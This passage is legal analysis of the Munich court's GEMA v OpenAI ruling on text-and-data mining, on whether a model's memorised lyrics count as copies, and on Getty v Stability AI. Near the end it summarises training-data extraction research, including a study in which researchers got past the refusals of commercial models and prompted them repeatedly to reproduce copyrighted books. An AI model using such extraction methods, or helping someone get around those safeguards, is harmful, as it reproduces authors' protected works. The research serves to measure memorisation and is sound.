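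Alternatively, the law could let developers use works without asking but require them to pay. Hacker prefers this solution in his Verfassungsblog article and suggests a royalty set by law or a lump-sum levy for collecting societies, which could depend on the type of output or on whether the AI system is commercially available. He also considers requiring prior consent instead of the opt-out, either for all commercial AI or only for general-purpose models and uses such as entertainment. Under the narrower rule, commercial medical AI, for example, could remain under the opt-out. Open Future proposes a collective payment tied to training, and notes that the French AI developer Mistral has called for a European content levy.

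Hacker supports payment and still thinks that Article 4 covers training. The strict reading makes a statutory payment harder to justify, because a paid exception must still pass the three-step test. If training conflicts with normal exploitation, as Dornis and Stober maintain, payment cannot remove the conflict, and the only option left is licences that rightsholders are free to refuse.

The US think tank ITIF opposes broad mandatory licensing of training data. In *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), it recommends targeted measures to address demonstrated harm from AI output and a lack of transparency.

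### The reform debate in Brussels

The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested a study of these issues, *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025). On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a non-legislative resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). The Initiative Urheberrecht welcomed it as a "strong signal" in *"Voss Report" receives overwhelming majority!* (2026), a statement whose title refers to Axel Voss, the member who led the work. The European composers' and songwriters' alliance, ECSA (2026), also praised the vote.

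Parliament noted "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to training and asked for swift clarification. It did not endorse the view that Article 4 excludes generative AI. It stated that generative AI competes directly with creators and that all exceptions must pass the three-step test, but it did not say that training fails the test.

Parliament called for voluntary collective licences in each sector and insisted that rightsholders remain free to refuse and to set their price. It asked the Commission to look for a way to pay them for past uses, but opposed any global training licence for a flat-rate payment. That position is hard to reconcile with the lump-sum levy Hacker suggests.

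In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission assumed that Article 4 is relevant to general-purpose models. Citing recital 105 of the AI Act, it wrote that providers of these models need permission to mine works whose rightsholders have opted out. It promised to examine the impact of the mining exceptions when it reviews the directive and to explore new measures on licensing. It left the interpretation of Article 4 to the Court of Justice.

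The review is under way. The Commission published a call for evidence in spring 2026, which the law firm CMS describes in *Is the EU's copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026). It opened a more detailed consultation on 29 September, with responses due by 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate part on AI licensing and enforcement. As the word "potential" indicates, the Commission had not committed to new legislation.

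Two weeks after the deadline, Germany and ten other member states urged it to act, as reported in Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

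## How the court read the exception

LG München I agreed with OpenAI that the mining exception applies to the training of language models, contrary to the strict view of Dornis and Stober, and that it permits the copies a developer needs to build a training corpus. But it held, against OpenAI, that the exception does not permit a copy of a work that remains in the model. Its reasoning, at paragraphs 191 to 211, depends on the three phases into which it divided the process at paragraph 166.

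### The three phases

German legal writers disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training texts and whether section 44b covers such copies. The court thought they disagree partly because they assume different facts. Some copies are made only to digitize a work or prepare it for analysis, while others remain in the model, and an argument about one kind may not hold for the other. The court therefore assigned the copies to successive phases.

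In phase 1, the developer builds the corpus by extracting the training material and converting it into a machine-readable format. In phase 2, the developer trains the model, which the court describes as analysing the material and enriching it with meta-information. In phase 3, people enter prompts into the trained model and receive outputs.

The court took this scheme from a 2016 article by the legal scholar Spindler and from the Hamburg Regional Court's 2024 ruling in the LAION case. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* reports that the Hamburg court also commented on the general exception, though it did not have to. The Hamburg dispute was about copying for a dataset, which belongs to phase 1. GEMA's claims concerned phase 2, in which the lyrics entered the models, and phase 3, in which the chatbot displayed them.

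Calling phase 1 the "pre-training phase" can mislead. Meese uses this label, and so does Förster (2026) in *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law professor's lecture slides that set out the ruling phase by phase. Developers, however, use "pre-training" for the first and longest stage of training, when software adjusts the model's parameters on the whole corpus. The court's technical description at paragraph 15 uses the word more broadly, for both converting texts into tokens and forming the parameters. The court's legal scheme puts the conversion in phase 1 and the forming of the parameters in phase 2. Anyone who hears that the exception covers "pre-training" in the developers' sense will think that the court approved the stage in which a model memorises lyrics.

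### Why the exception covers the corpus

The court began at paragraph 194 with the principle that analysis alone does not infringe copyright. A program that extracts only uncreative information from works does not affect the authors' interest in exploiting them.

The court's examples of preparatory copying, at paragraph 195, are converting a work into another digital format and storing it in a computer's working memory. Section 44b permits such copies because they serve only the later analysis. Nobody reads a lyric for pleasure when it is stored as token numbers on a server, and such a copy does not replace a songbook or licensed lyrics page. The court calls this a merely "technical" enjoyment of the work. It also used this idea to explain why authors receive no payment, since purely preparatory copying does not affect the interest that payment would protect. CMS's law firm summary, *GEMA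 vs. OpenAI*, also presents this as the idea behind the exception.

The court then considered whether the exception applies to artificial intelligence. It agreed with OpenAI that the Commission's 2018 policy paper showed that the EU legislature knew about the use of data for training, but added that the result would be the same if the legislature had not known (paragraph 197). Recital 3 of the 2019 Directive calls for "future-proof" legislation that does not restrict technological development, and recital 18 mentions the development of new applications or technologies. The court also relied on *Austro-Mechana*, a 2022 judgment in which the Court of Justice endorsed technological neutrality, the principle that the law should describe rights and duties in general terms so that it does not favour one technology over another. It also cited the German legislature's express reference to machine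 learning.

These sources support the court's conclusion to different degrees. The mention of new technologies in recital 18 is weak evidence. A later sentence in the same recital would have served the court better, because it directly concerns Article 4 and states a purpose. In the English text of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), that sentence gives one aim of the general exception as "to encourage innovation also in the private sector".

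The court concluded at paragraph 200 that section 44b covers copying to prepare a model's training corpus, and added that this copying was not in dispute. Its view of phase 1 was therefore not necessary for the result. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had lawful access to each source, and it did not have to decide whether an opt-out had removed the nine lyrics from the exception. A developer can cite the paragraph as the considered opinion of a specialised court, but not as a finding that OpenAI collected these lyrics lawfully.

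The scheme is also less precise about the short-lived copies that a training program makes in working memory. The court assigned storage in working memory to phase 1, although much of this storage happens during phase 2. The court's reasoning about purpose suggests that the exception covers these copies, since they serve the analysis and disappear once the program has processed the passage. But the court did not expressly discuss them, and CMS notes that the legal position of acts directly connected with training itself remains unclear.

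### Taking over a text is more than extracting information

The court held that the exception does not cover memorised lyrics, both because memorising a text is not mining (paragraphs 201 to 203) and because the resulting copy does not serve mining (paragraphs 204 to 211).

To explain its first reason, the court described the information that a developer can extract through mining when training a language model. This includes abstract rules of syntax, common terms and connections of meaning, as well as features of expression such as word choice, range of expression and repetition. The developer may transfer all of it into the model's parameters.

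This broad reading of information allows a program to analyse the features of expression that Dornis and Stober would exclude. For example, a model may learn from thousands of lyrics that pop choruses repeat the song's title, that lines often rhyme in pairs and that a certain songwriter prefers short words.

Memorisation goes beyond text and data mining because, in the court's words, the models had not only evaluated the lyrics but taken them over completely into their parameters. This reasoning built on the court's earlier finding that the models contained copies in the legal sense. A lyricist keeps control of a lyric when software only extracts patterns that others can use, but loses part of that control when the model retains the lyric itself. Förster says the models took over the texts' specific, protected wording as well as analysing their meaning.

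The court also found that the justification for free use did not apply. The legislature required neither permission nor payment for text and data mining because it assumed that automated evaluation of mere information does not affect the author's interest in exploiting the work. The court held at paragraph 205 that this assumption fails when training produces an additional copy of the work in the model.

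### The copy in the model serves no further analysis

The second reason rests on the wording of Article 4(1), which covers reproductions "for the purposes of text and data mining". The court read section 44b(2) the same way, as covering only copies that have a specific purpose and are necessary for mining. It held that copies in a model serve no further data analysis (paragraph 206).

A corpus copy easily passes this test, because the software cannot analyse a lyric without its text. The memorised lyric arises during the analysis, but the software does not need it to extract patterns. If an engineer could remove the lyric from the finished parameters without changing anything else, the developer would lose the song text but no general information about language.

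OpenAI had told the court that its models were not designed to reproduce training data. The court replied at paragraph 211 that, if so, the copies were unintentional and had therefore not been made for mining. It added that the result would be the same if OpenAI had made them deliberately, because they would still serve no further analysis.

The court based its decision on the purpose of the copying, not its duration, but some summaries confuse the two. Norton Rose Fulbright's note *A landmark decision in Munich* says that the exception does not apply because the models memorise lyrics permanently, which exceeds "transient analysis". GEMA had argued something similar. But Article 4(2) can allow a developer to keep a corpus in regular use for a long time, and a memorised lyric would fail the court's test even if the developer withdrew the model after a week.

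The court supported its reading with three recitals (paragraph 207). Recital 3, which it had used to extend the exception to AI, also refers to maintaining a high level of copyright protection. Recital 8 states that mining requires the rightsholder's permission if no exception applies. Recital 18 says rightsholders should remain able to license uses outside the research exception and outside the older exceptions in the InfoSoc Directive.

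The recitals fit the court's reading but do not settle the matter, and the court's argument rests mainly on the words "for the purposes of". The sentence in recital 8 states what follows once a court has decided that no exception applies, but not how to decide that. The licensing sentence in recital 18 does not mention the general exception, so it cannot define that exception's limits. Recital 3 names both innovation and protection as aims and leaves the balance to the individual rules.

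### Clear wording and the refusal to go beyond it

OpenAI had asked for a reading that favours innovation. The court rejected any such reading that would cover copies in the model, "in view of the clear wording" (paragraph 208, Meese's translation). It also refused to ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the exception. A court of first instance may refer such a question but does not have to, and the Munich judges thought the case so clearly outside Article 4 that they saw no need to (paragraph 311).

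Elsewhere in the judgment, when considering whether OpenAI had acted negligently, the judges agreed with the company that no highest court had yet clarified the scope of the mining exceptions and that no clearly dominant opinion had formed (paragraph 233). A court can be sure of its own answer while others disagree, but the disagreement is a reason to treat the claim of clear wording with some caution.

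The court then considered whether to apply the exception by analogy. In German and EU law, a court may apply a rule to a situation its wording does not cover only if the legislature left the gap unintentionally and the interests at stake are comparable to those in the situation it did regulate. The court was willing to assume such a gap, because the legislature might not have known that models can memorise works, but it held that the interests are not comparable.

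The court read the exception as covering preparatory copies, which do not endanger the exploitation of a work. A copy in a model, by contrast, lastingly impairs that exploitation and harms the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The exception provides no payment, so extending it to copies in a model would leave authors without protection. The court saw a clear conflict between such an extension and recital 17, under which the harm to rightsholders is minimal.

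The recital supports this less directly than the court suggests, because it describes harm as minimal only for the research exception. The next sentence rules out compensation under both mining exceptions. One can infer that the legislature also expected little harm from commercial mining, since it would otherwise have had no reason to deny payment. That inference helps the court, but it is not in the recital's text.

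The court's last argument against the analogy was that it would place the whole risk of memorisation on the rightsholder whose work the model has copied, even though memorisation arises solely in the sphere of those who operate models. PwC's summary *LG München* refers to the defendants' sphere, but the court referred to operators of models in general, so the argument applies equally to OpenAI's competitors.

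Several findings in the judgment explain this allocation, although the court made them when it dealt with liability and negligence. OpenAI selected the lyrics as training data, prepared the dataset, designed the models and trained them (paragraphs 263 and 277). A lyricist has no influence over these steps. The court also found that OpenAI had known about memorisation since at least 2021. That year, Carlini and other computer scientists published a study in which they extracted training data from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI helped them confirm that more than 600 of the extracted passages appeared word for word in the training data, and one of the study's authors worked for the company. In 2023, researchers extracted a considerable amount of training data from a later model, 3.5-turbo, and informed OpenAI before publishing.

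Given this history, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk of memorisation. The history does not show that OpenAI could have avoided memorisation for every text, a question the court considered next.

### If developers cannot prevent memorisation

At paragraph 209 the court held that if the state of the art offers no way to prevent a model from memorising its training data, the mining exception does not cover training models on copyrighted data. It thus rejected the argument that the law must tolerate memorisation as an unavoidable by-product. The court acknowledged a policy debate about a new exception that would permit such training in return for payment to authors, and it referred to a German symposium on collective payment models. But it noted that current law contains no such exception.

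The sentence is conditional, and the court did not decide whether the condition is met. It found that no known method prevents regurgitation in every case (paragraph 25), but that does not settle whether developers can prevent memorisation of particular works.

Read literally, paragraph 209 could exclude almost all language-model training from the exception, because no developer can guarantee that a large model will memorise nothing. On that reading, developers could copy protected works into a corpus but could hardly ever train a language model on them without permission. The court's statement that the exception applies to training in principle would then have almost no practical effect. Förster raises this concern when he asks whether the Munich position amounts to a de facto ban on language models, since nobody can license all the training data.

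A narrower reading fits the rest of the judgment better, under which training loses the exception's protection to the extent that it leaves a protected work in the model, and the developer cannot excuse that result as technically unavoidable. The sentence in paragraph 209 directly follows the court's remarks on who should bear the risk, and it addresses the same kind of plea. The court's order also concerns only the nine memorised lyrics, although OpenAI trained its models on far more protected material. Still, paragraph 209 itself does not state this limit, so rightsholders can cite the paragraph for the broader proposition.

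### The court did not ban unlicensed training

Many early accounts overstated the ruling's scope. CTV News' *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case*, a news agency report from the day of the judgment, said OpenAI "was not entitled to use song lyrics to train" its AI without licences. Some law firms wrote much the same. Norton Rose Fulbright describes the infringement as training on copyrighted lyrics without a licence. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* concludes from the finding about copies in the model that AI training itself requires a licence.

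The court's order prohibits the two OpenAI companies from reproducing the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, as they did in models 4 and 4o, and from reproducing the lyrics or making them available in the chatbot's outputs. It does not mention collecting the lyrics, storing them in a corpus or analysing them, and GEMA had not asked the court to prohibit any of those activities.

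Paragraph 228 also suggests that the court thought a model could be unlicensed without infringing copyright. OpenAI had warned that an injunction would harm third parties who depend on its technology. The court replied that other models would stay on the market, both models that do not infringe copyright and models whose operators hold licences. It would hardly have needed to mention the two separately if every unlicensed model infringed copyright.

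The misunderstanding has several likely sources. One is a remark the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, made when she announced the ruling. Hallam (2025), in *OpenAI loses song lyrics copyright case in German court*, reported for the broadcaster DW that she said anyone who builds something with other people's content must pay for it or obtain permission. That sounds like a rule about all training. The written reasons are narrower, because the court accepted an exception that lets developers copy works for analysis without paying.

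The published version of the judgment includes an editor's headnote, which is not part of the court's own text. It states that section 44b covers copies made in creating the training material but not those made in training the model. The headnote cites paragraph 193, but there the court excluded only copies that go further than the analysis and remain in the model, and it repeated that the exceptions apply to training in principle. A reader who stops at the headnote can easily conclude that all of phase 2 needs a licence.

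*GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a note by the law firm De Bandt, states the rule more accurately. According to its summary, the mining exceptions may apply to AI training, but only insofar as it does not lead to the memorisation of protected works. A developer might still need a licence to train on a particular work if the exception's conditions are not met, for example because the rightsholder has validly opted out. The Munich court did not have to apply those conditions.

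### Why the exception does not cover outputs

OpenAI defended the chatbot's answers with other exceptions, but the court also examined the mining exceptions (paragraphs 281 to 283) and rejected them in a few sentences. An answer that contains a lyric involves two separate uses of it, and the exceptions cover neither.

The first use is reproduction. When the chatbot displays a lyric, it creates a copy in the working memory of the user's device and another in the chat history on OpenAI's cloud servers (paragraph 274). Section 44b covers only copies necessary for mining, and OpenAI had not explained how copies in an answer could serve that purpose. A user who asks for a chorus normally wants to read or sing it. The research exception did not apply either, because the court had already found that OpenAI was not a research organisation.

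The court also found that the chatbot makes the lyrics available to the public, because practically anyone with an internet connection can call them up at a time and place of their choice. Copyright law treats making a work available as a separate use from copying, and the mining exceptions do not cover it.

The directive supports this last point. Article 5, on digital teaching, directly follows the general mining exception and creates an exception that also applies to the right of communication to the public under Article 3 of the InfoSoc Directive. The European Parliament and Council therefore included that right where they wanted to.

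The ruling on making the lyrics available to ChatGPT's users does not depend on how memorisation works or why the model contains a copy. Even if a higher court decided that Article 4 covers lyrics memorised in the model's parameters, OpenAI would need another defence for making them available.

### "36 Grad" in the three phases

The court's scheme is easiest to follow with a single lyric, such as "36 Grad", a song about summer heat and dancing whose four-line chorus has 25 words.

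In phase 1, an automated program copied a web page containing the lyric. OpenAI said that each of the nine lyrics came from a page that did not use robots.txt, the standard file for instructing such programs, to block Common Crawl's crawler. The developers then converted the text into tokens and gave each distinct token a number. The first and third lines of the chorus both begin with the title, so they start with the same numbers. These copies are reproductions, but they serve only to prepare the text for analysis. Section 44b covers them if OpenAI had lawful access and no valid opt-out applied.

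In phase 2, the training software processed the numbers and adjusted the model's parameters. It could extract information from this chorus, for example that the lines rhyme in pairs, that a title phrase can return at the start of a line, and that "Grad" often follows a number. Extracting such information is mining, but the court found that the lyric itself had also entered the parameters and that simple questions could retrieve it. That copy was not information about the song, and OpenAI did not need it for any further analysis.

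In phase 3, GEMA's lawyers asked for the chorus of "36 Grad", and the chatbot produced it word for word. They then asked for the first verse, and the chatbot invented one. OpenAI argued that these were separate outputs from separate prompts and that a fragment of a lyric is not automatically protected. The court treated the exchange as one output and held that the chorus was a protected work in its own right. It pointed to the rhymes, the repeated opening and how the text turns heat and a missing fan into a feeling of pleasure. The chorus remained recognisable despite the invented verse.

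This exchange does not fully support the court's general statement that the models took over the lyrics completely, because the only original text it shows is the chorus of "36 Grad". GEMA said the models held the full lyrics and the random selection of tokens caused the errors. The difference has little effect on the exception, because the reproduction right also protects parts of a work and the chorus alone was enough.

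The result would have been different if the model had learned only patterns from the lyrics, such as paired rhymes and repeated titles. A user who asked for a song about a heatwave would then have received new lines that followed those patterns. OpenAI would still have copied the lyrics into its corpus and analysed them, but GEMA would have had no recognisable chorus to show the court, either in the model or in its answer.

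## Whether the model contains a copy of the lyrics

OpenAI needed the mining exception only if models 4 and 4o contained copies of the nine lyrics. Without such copies, GEMA would have lost its claim about the models themselves, though OpenAI would still have been responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's replies. LG München I therefore decided whether the models contained copies, at paragraphs 165 to 190, before it considered any exception.

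OpenAI denied that GEMA's evidence showed the lyrics were in the models. It also denied that lyrics contained in a model would legally be a reproduction.

### What GEMA asked and what the chatbot answered

GEMA's lawyers submitted screenshots of one conversation for each song, in which they named the song and asked for its words, chorus or verses. They used several accounts. The chatbot did not search the web during these conversations, so the words in its answers must have come from the prompts or the model rather than from a website.

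The instructions for the lyrics-expert agents also described them as able to reproduce songs correctly and completely. OpenAI objected that this role had pushed the model off its "neutral" course, and that the lawyers had provoked the answers by testing their prompts several times. The role may well have made the agents more likely to answer, and to invent a verse when they could not reproduce one. But it contained no lyrics, so it cannot explain why the agents reproduced a chorus correctly.

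OpenAI also pointed out that almost none of the answers were faithful to the lyrics from beginning to end. It called them hallucinations, meaning invented or false output, rather than regurgitated training data. The court looked instead for original parts of the lyrics that remained recognisable. It had no doubts about "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", because the chatbot had reproduced such large parts of them. For each of the other four songs, it identified a passage that the chatbot had reproduced exactly or almost exactly among invented lines.

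| Song | Matching passage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 words |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 words |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, with different punctuation | 34 words |
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | 74 words |

The court gave word counts only for the two shortest passages. To decide whether copyright protects such fragments, it followed the Court of Justice's case law, under which an author's choice, order and combination of words can be creative, though single words are not. It applied this test to each passage separately. In "Männer", every line begins with the title word followed by a verb. The court found originality in the tension between outward strength and inner fragility, and held that even these 15 words were a protected part of the work.

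These findings come from the part of the judgment about the chatbot's output (paragraphs 244 to 256), but they also show how closely the answers followed the originals. The answer for "Es schneit" contained the chorus three times, with its last word spelled "gehn", "gehen" and "geh'n". Random selection among nearly equivalent tokens would produce such small differences.

### OpenAI's riddle

OpenAI tried to show that a chatbot can produce lyrics without having memorised them. It gave the court a prompt with 13 small tasks, each with a one-word answer, and an instruction to join the answers into one sentence. One task asked for six times six. Another asked for the surname of Manuel, Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup (Neuer, which also means "new"). The last described an electric fan and asked for the common German word for it. The combined answers gave the opening of the "Atemlos"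 chorus, interrupted by "36 grad" and followed by "kein ventilator" (no fan).

A chatbot that had never processed either song could solve the riddle, because the prompt contains everything needed to work out the words. A match between an output and a lyric is therefore weak evidence that the model contains the lyric if the user has supplied the content.

The court accepted that users can provoke outputs, but it thought OpenAI's example supported GEMA (paragraphs 173 and 174). OpenAI had needed a long series of instructions that led away from the meaning of the songs, while GEMA had asked a few simple questions. OpenAI's prompt used more than a hundred words to obtain 13. GEMA's lawyers asked for the chorus of "36 Grad" and received 25 words, and the title in their request accounts for only four of them.

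The court also ruled out that the chatbot had matched the lyrics by chance, because they were long and complex. It rejected the idea that the chatbot had created the same texts independently, since OpenAI had trained the models on these lyrics.

### Why exact and invented lines can appear together

GEMA explained the errors by distinguishing the model from the program that selects its words. Once training ends, it argued, the parameters are fixed, so the same input always leads to the same probabilities for the next token. Randomness enters only when the chatbot selects a token. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects less likely tokens, and at zero it always selects the most likely one. For memorised text, GEMA said, the probability of the correct token is often close to 100%, so the text comes out consistently despite the random selection.

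Errors can still accumulate. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 99% and the chatbot selects tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It will then reproduce a 40-token chorus without error about 67% of the time, but a 300-token lyric only about 5% of the time. An early error may also make errors in the following lines more likely.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said that its technology has no separate selection program that runs after the model, and that always choosing the most likely token can trap a model in repetitive loops. It also said that it repeatedly adjusts the parameters after the initial training, partly to prevent output that matches training texts.

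The mixture of exact and invented lines could equally have come from models that held the complete lyrics, as GEMA claimed, or from models that had memorised the chorus, which websites and songs repeat often, but only scraps of the verses. A more direct test was conceivable, because OpenAI's API can return token probabilities before temperature and random selection affect them (paragraph 23). Researchers use similar values to measure the probability a model assigns to a text.

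The court mentioned such methods but did not rely on them. It held that if the training data are known, comparing them with sufficiently long outputs from simple prompts is enough (paragraph 171). This comparison was reasonable for deciding whether the models had memorised protected parts of the songs, but less suited to showing how much of each lyric they had memorised.

### From a memorised text to a reproduction

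The court applied both parts of the German definition of a reproduction, physical fixation and perceptibility, to the models.

The court found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters (paragraphs 182 to 186). It reasoned that training had given the parameters specific values, and that these values embodied the lyrics because users could retrieve them. The court considered it irrelevant that the values express only probabilities. It also cited recital 5 of the InfoSoc Directive, which says that copyright should respond to new forms of exploitation.

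The court then stated that it is sufficient for a fixation if the statistical information derived from training enables the model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. OpenAI had used almost the same words to describe what its models do instead of storing texts. The court accepted much of OpenAI's technical description but drew the opposite legal conclusion from it. It left open how memorisation works in detail and whether to call the process storing, copying or reflecting what the model has learned.

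Comparisons with two file formats supported this conclusion. An MP3 file discards the parts of a recording that people cannot hear, yet copyright law treats it as a copy of the music. A fixation therefore does not have to preserve the original data exactly. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture across the file, so a fixation does not have to keep the parts of a work together either.

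Both comparisons answer the objections that the model changes the lyrics and breaks them up, but not the objection that nobody can separate one lyric from everything else in the model. Each file normally represents one recording or picture, and ordinary software decodes it the same way every time, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for "Bochum", a recipe and a letter to the tax office.

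For the second part of the definition, the court relied on the principle that a work counts as perceptible even if people need technical aids to perceive it. The Court of Justice had applied this principle to the memory cards of mobile phones and the internal memory of MP3 players. Here the aids were the chatbot, a device with a screen, and a simple prompt (paragraph 189).

OpenAI argued that a copy must allow the lyrics to be played back repeatedly, wording found in section 16(2) of the German Act. The court replied that GEMA had met this requirement anyway, with further outputs for all nine songs. Some came from asking for a song's guitar chords and then, if necessary, for its words. The court added that the legislature had included the wording in 1965 to make clear that records, tapes and films were copies, not to narrow the reproduction right.

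The judges also said that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, though they acknowledged that a leading German commentary disagrees. On the judges' view, a filter that keeps a lyric out of the chatbot's answers does not remove the copy from the model. The case did not depend on this point, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics with ordinary questions.

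### No identifiable record

OpenAI's strongest argument was that the models contain no identifiable record of any lyric (paragraph 96). It accepted that the lyrics had contributed to adjusting the parameters. But it argued that earlier technologies always had a specific set of data that embodied the work, even if the data were fragmented, whereas no parameter or group of parameters in a language model represents a particular text. OpenAI added that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt, and that there is no defined procedure for playing a lyric back.

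The point about probabilities is the weaker one, because the sound of an MP3 also arises only when a player decodes the file. Fixed parameters already determine which probabilities a given prompt will produce, before anyone calculates them. A prompt that contains only a song's title cannot supply the lyrics.

The absence of a separable record is harder to dismiss, because it is a real difference between a model and a file. The Munich court held that the law does not require such a record (paragraphs 184 and 185). Some scholars derive the requirement from decisions of the Court of Justice, which in 2018 denied copyright protection to the taste of a spreadable cheese. That court reasoned that people experience taste subjectively, so nobody could identify the work precisely. The Munich court answered that these decisions concern what counts as a work and do not narrow the reproduction right.

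This answer is convincing because the exact words of "Männer" are known. A rule that exempted a text just because its traces overlap with those of other texts would also fit badly with a right that covers copies in any form. But the missing record makes proof harder. An outsider can open an MP3 and hear what it contains, but usually has to prompt a model to find out what it has memorised. The court must then distinguish a memorised text from one that a capable model could compose on its own, and for short or conventional passages that distinction is a matter of degree.

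### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached a seemingly opposite result. In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was not an infringing copy of the photographs Stability AI had trained it on.

SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that in the English case, the picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked a link to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts concerned. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which here meant importing and distributing an article that is itself an infringing copy.

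Getty argued that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy because making its weights, or parameters, would have infringed copyright if done in the UK (Adde, 2026). William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The judge therefore had to decide whether an article can be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy.

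She decided that it cannot. In a passage quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), she relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so the model's form did not defeat Getty's claim. Getty lost because she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by another law firm, Wiggin, 2025).

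The evidence also differed. The judge accepted that models can memorise images, but found no evidence that this one had memorised any of Getty's works. She noted that the training set was about 220 terabytes and the model's weights only 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one. That ratio means the model cannot store its whole training set, but it does not rule out memorisation of a few items, and memorising nine song lyrics was enough for liability in Munich.

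Taylor Wessing concludes that the two courts' approaches are comparable and that the outcomes differ because of what was proved. This is largely right. The English judge asked whether the model had ever contained a copy, and the Munich judges found that theirs did. But there is still some tension between their descriptions of parameters. The English judge called the weights purely the product of learned patterns and features, which is close to how OpenAI describes its own models. The Munich court thought that learned patterns can embody a text if a user can retrieve it from them. The English judge did not have to decide whether the same is true of a photograph that someone had actually retrieved.

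Her ruling is not final either. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives 2026 as the year of the Court of Appeal hearing.

### How much text researchers have extracted

The Munich court drew on research that began well before ChatGPT. In a 2021 study, Carlini and his co-authors gave GPT-2 the beginning of a text and examined how it continued. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) reports that the continuations often matched the training data for 50 to more than 100 tokens. A 2023 study of later models recovered passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

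Researchers have since settled on a standard test. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The test shows whether the model can reproduce a single passage, but not whether a user could obtain a whole work.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied that possibility in *Extracting books from production language models*, using four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then repeatedly asked it to go on. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

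In response to plain requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. The researchers had to overcome the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

These results come from single runs with different settings, so they do not rank the models. They are also not typical, since the researchers tried eleven books still in copyright and most attempts yielded 10% of the text or less. But a low figure does not prove that a model has memorised little, because a refusal keeps the text out of the answer without removing it from the parameters.

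The amount of extractable text also varies greatly between works. Taylor Wessing reports that in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case decided in June 2025, an expert could not get any version of Meta's Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Yet researchers had extracted nearly the whole first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes that result and warns against careless measurements.

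Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, which reported that modified versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which GEMA had also sued over. The researchers gave the models detailed plot summaries, generated 100 answers for each excerpt and counted every match of at least five consecutive words anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that five-word phrases often match by coincidence and that the summaries may have supplied the matching words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% although no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. The paper also contains genuine matches of several hundred words, which Cooper does not dispute.

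Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, to exclude coincidence. By that standard, the 74 words from "Über den Wolken" are strong evidence of memorisation, the 34 from "Es schneit" fall just short, and the passages from "36 Grad" and "Männer" are clearly too short. The titles in the prompts also supplied some of the matching words, including four of the 15 in "Männer".

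This undermines the court's finding less than it might seem to. German words often consist of more tokens than English ones, so the passages are somewhat longer in tokens than the comparison suggests. More importantly, GEMA asked for a particular song and received consecutive lines from it, rather than searching thousands of answers for chance matches with any song. Both sides also agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. Coincidence is a poor explanation even for "Männer", though that answer alone would be weak evidence. The further outputs strengthen the case, but the judgment does not reproduce them or give the length of their verbatim passages.

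### Whether memorisation should decide copyright questions

Cooper calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its output. This supports GEMA's use of the terms over OpenAI's claim that memorisation means regurgitation. Cooper also says that models can be copies of the training data they have memorised, but does not know how much this will matter when courts rule on infringement. Cooper's agreement with the Munich judgment is not fully independent, because the court cited an article Cooper wrote with the legal scholar James Grimmelmann. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a specific training text when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text can be reconstructed from the model.

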